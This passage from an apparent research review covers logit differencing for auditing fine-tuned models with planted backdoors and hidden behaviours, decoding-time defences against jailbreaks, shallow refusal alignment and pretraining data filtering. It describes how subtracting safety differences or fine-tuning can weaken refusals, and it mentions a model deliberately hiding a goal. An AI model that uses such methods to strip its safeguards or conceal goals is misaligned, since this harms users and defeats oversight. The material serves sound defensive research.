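Several auditing methods depend on this kind of leakage. Diff Mining looks for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely in unrelated text, and perplexity differencing relies on behaviours that appear after random openings. Perplexity differencing revealed planted behaviours in most of 76 test models, including many backdoors, without using their triggers. A capable model that was deliberately hiding a goal would probably not leak it this way.

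AuditBench shows that audit results depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The large gap between document-trained and transcript-trained models appears with several unrelated tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that success on one kind of model often does not carry over to another. They also acknowledge that all their models are narrow fine-tunes, so even the harder ones may be easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour developed gradually.

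Poorly made test models can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that compared a model with its base version and found real differences, but not the secret behaviour that the model was supposed to have. According to the post, the test model was at fault, not the agents.

One way to answer the objection is to weaken the planted signal. Diff Mining still worked when pretraining text outnumbered fine-tuning data by two to one, and Goodfire's medical test used only 5% bad advice. The harmful answers about a marriage were also a side effect, since the training data contained only medical advice. These setups are more realistic than pure narrow fine-tuning, but still much simpler than the training of a commercial model, which covers many subjects and has several stages.

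Another reply is to use models that nobody altered for an audit. Brzozowski and colleagues tested their method on models fine-tuned on four existing reasoning datasets, and it identified all four even when a model had been trained on a mixture of them. These datasets were not written for the test, though the fine-tuning was still narrow. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* goes further and looks for naturally occurring hidden behaviours in open models, but it briefly trains part of each model on a suspected behaviour instead of comparing logits.

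Evidence on logit differences from ordinary training is still limited to a few cases. Two are OLMo's reinforcement learning run and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. In the third, perplexity differencing found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct tended to bring up Chinese law and official political positions more than its base model did, though it did not find this in the other Qwen models tested. In all three cases, the effect was also visible in the model's ordinary output, so none of them shows that these methods can find a dangerous behaviour that other tests would miss.

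## Safety training as a difference between two models' outputs

Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests using the same kinds of fine-tuning that teach them to follow instructions, so the effect of safety training can also be expressed as the difference between a model's logits before and after training. A program can add this difference to another model's logits, as proxy-tuning did to reduce toxic output, or strengthen it, as amplification does in audits. The same arithmetic can also shrink or remove the difference, and published work has found that it can weaken a model's refusals.

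### A dial between helpfulness and harmlessness

If a user asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars, a helpful answer is a harmful one. Developers normally settle the balance between the two aims during training. Mitchell and colleagues moved the choice to the moment of writing. They tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B only to be helpful and another only to be harmless, and mixed the two implicit rewards:

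new logits = base + λ × (helpful − base) + (1 − λ) × (harmless − base)

At λ = 1 the outputs are steered only toward helpfulness, and at λ = 0 only toward harmlessness. If all three base terms are the same 7B model, they cancel, leaving a weighted average of the two tuned models' logits. The differences matter more when the first term is a larger model.

Mitchell and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the answers for helpfulness and harm. Changing λ moved the answers smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness, with no retraining. Using the 70B base model as the target gave more helpful answers at the same level of harm. But each value of λ applies to every request, even though the two aims conflict in only some of them.

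### Strengthening refusals

Later methods try to act only where a refusal is needed. The best-known early one is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first word, words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", are still among the top candidates. Their method raises these words' probabilities:

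1. The model answers 36 harmful questions. A copy of the model trains on the answers that refuse, and becomes the expert.
2. For the first two tokens of each new answer, the program considers only tokens that rank high in both models.
3. It scores each token as the original probability plus three times the difference between the expert's probability and the original one.
4. The original model writes the rest of the answer alone.

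The method subtracts probabilities instead of logits, so a ratio between two tiny probabilities cannot produce a huge score.

SafeDecoding reduced the success rate of six kinds of jailbreak against the chatbot Vicuna 7B from 40–100% to 0–9%. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10, and generation took 7% longer. However, any answer containing a refusal phrase counted as safe, and Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 250 answers began with a refusal but then complied with the request. GPT-4's ratings of harm, which don't depend on such phrases, also fell sharply, so the improvement is real but probably smaller than the success rates suggest. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) found that SafeDecoding preserved helpfulness but improved safety only slightly in a comparison on requests for adult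 content.

SafeDecoding also fails if the answer already has a harmful opening. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) addresses this with a 1.1-billion-parameter expert model trained to return to a refusal after such an opening. The small model drafts tokens for the large one, as in speculative decoding, and the program tracks how often the combined prediction agrees with the draft. Frequent agreement suggests the request is harmless, so the program relies mainly on the large model. When agreement is low, the program gives the small model more weight and also allows tokens that only the small model ranks highly.

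The table shows the percentage of harmful answers when the first 20 tokens were already harmful. "Further training" means training the large model itself to recover from such openings.

| | No defence | SafeDecoding | Further training | Small expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4 | 30.6 | not tested | 5.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8 | 68.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |

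The small expert hardly increased refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects (20.8% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 20.0% without it and 28.4% with SafeDecoding). It made the 13B model about 30% faster per token but lowered its score on school arithmetic from 32.3 to 26.5, presumably because the small expert is poor at arithmetic.

*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) extended the approach to models with different vocabularies. It mixed the predictions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into the first few tokens of answers by five other models, three of which had lost much of their safety training when they were specialised in medicine, finance or mathematics. It generated three candidate answers for each request, and another model picked the safest. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. On WildJailbreak, which has longer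 and more disguised requests, it rose by only 1.5 points, to 21.0%.

As a side effect, ALIGNBEAM made the base model Llama 3.1 8B refuse 40.0% of harmless prompts on one test, up from 5.6%. A much simpler method, which starts each answer with a fixed opening, produced slightly more refusals than ALIGNBEAM, both on all four sets of harmful requests and on harmless ones. For this model, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the answer begins, whichever method is used to begin it.

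Another option is to subtract an unsafe model's logits, but Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *CARE* that this can ruin the text. Steering every token this way reduced harmful answers from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score fell from 64.5 to nearly zero. Much of this collapse is probably due to their rule, which subtracts the unsafe model's logits without increasing the weight on the main model's, so at α = 1 only the difference between the two is left. Contrastive decoding collapsed in the same way without its plausibility constraint.

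Hu and colleagues then applied the subtraction only to answers that a separate safety classifier had flagged. The program deletes the last 40 tokens and rewrites them with steering. This reduced harmful answers to 4.57% and kept quality at 49.6. Deciding when to intervene mattered more than the subtraction itself, since replacing the subtraction with a short self-criticism, which the model writes into its own answer, gave about the same rate of harmful answers (4.53%) and higher quality (56.0).

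Some methods steer both a model's activations and its token predictions. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes one of them, SafeInfer, which first changes the activations using examples of safe answers and then adjusts the predictions.

### Why the first tokens matter so much

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) explains why changing a few tokens can have such a large effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues ran chat models and their base versions over the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training had mainly taught the models to begin with a refusal.

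Base models can continue a refusal once it has begun. Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", it did so for 2.1%. Chat models, in turn, often continue a harmful answer that has already begun.

If a safety-trained model's predictions later in a harmful answer are close to the base model's, safety training has probably left the underlying knowledge in place, so a refusal doesn't show that the model can't give the answer. Comparing the predictions also doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge the model has, because an answer can be harmful in intent and still be wrong or useless.

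Newer training methods can affect tokens further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that, between positions 20 and 100, suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training does. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) uses a form of contrastive decoding to keep Llama 3.1 8B's predictions very different from its base model's throughout an answer.

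Models can also recognize harm beyond the opening of an answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal state distinguishes harmful text more clearly as an answer gets longer, though the signal is strongest if the program inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's reply. Shallow refusals therefore result from common training methods, and developers can train models to refuse at greater depth, although this would still suppress the models' knowledge rather than delete it.

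### Removing dangerous material before training

The alternative is to keep a model from learning the material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the main training documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and this filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

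The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subject, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens intended to restore that knowledge. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison.

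Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information from a document in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood such documents combined with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. They acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a lot, but think that good training data would be hard to obtain. The stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

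Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. The main side effect was slightly worse performance in biology, the neighbouring subject.

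In Rathi and Radford's tests, a model trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, and still answered other questions. This counts against the worry that a filtered model may refuse poorly because it doesn't understand the danger. The filtered model seems to have learned to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. It was worse at telling fields within medicine apart, so developers could not easily train it to refuse some medical questions and answer others.

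*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering the data. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone.

Commercial developers have begun to filter the training data of much larger models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training before releasing its weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), this lowered the model's score on the company's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous version's. The modest drop is consistent with *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which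 questions whether filtering can limit skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

Filtering pretraining data is also hard to get right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls experiments with pretraining data expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback. A developer who finds a gap in the filter after training may have to retrain the model from scratch, but can immediately change a safety difference that is added during generation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data filtering among the most durable defences and recommends combining it with others.

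### Who can see the logits

A model's developer can see all of its logits, and so can anyone who runs a downloaded copy. Customers of a commercial service see only the scores the company returns, and for GPT-3.5 these were too few to steer more than one token. Limits differ between services and can change.

Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold logits. The full set of scores contains much more information about a model than the words it writes, so it would help a competitor train a copy.

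The restriction affects defenders too. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that decoding-time defences need output logits or internal states. A customer who wants stronger refusals from a closed model therefore can't add them this way, although the provider can. Outside auditors also can't use methods such as Diff Mining on a closed model unless the company gives them special access.

None of this applies to models with published weights. The user's own computer calculates the logits, and the user can change any software that hides them. The developer can't monitor requests, filter answers or recall downloaded copies, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights.

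### How much the arithmetic adds to the risk

Logit arithmetic is a concern mainly because it changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested their safeguards against fine-tuning, hostile prompts and changes to internal states, but not against combinations of several models' outputs. Developers usually test each model by itself, so they can miss what it does in combination with others.

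But people who can read all of a model's logits usually have its weights, which give them other ways to avoid refusals. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, even by accident. The medical model in Chawla and colleagues' tests refused only about 40% of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench before they steered it. Many developers also publish base models that never had safety training. For closed models, jailbreak prompts are a more practical threat, since they don't require access to logits.

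The second argument is stronger for most models. Refusals were already weak before logit arithmetic made the weakness easier to see, and hiding logits protects only models whose weights are also private. The arithmetic could matter more for very large open models, which few people can afford to fine-tune. Even there, it can only use what at least one of the combined models has learned, so removing dangerous knowledge before training helps against this method, fine-tuning and jailbreaks.
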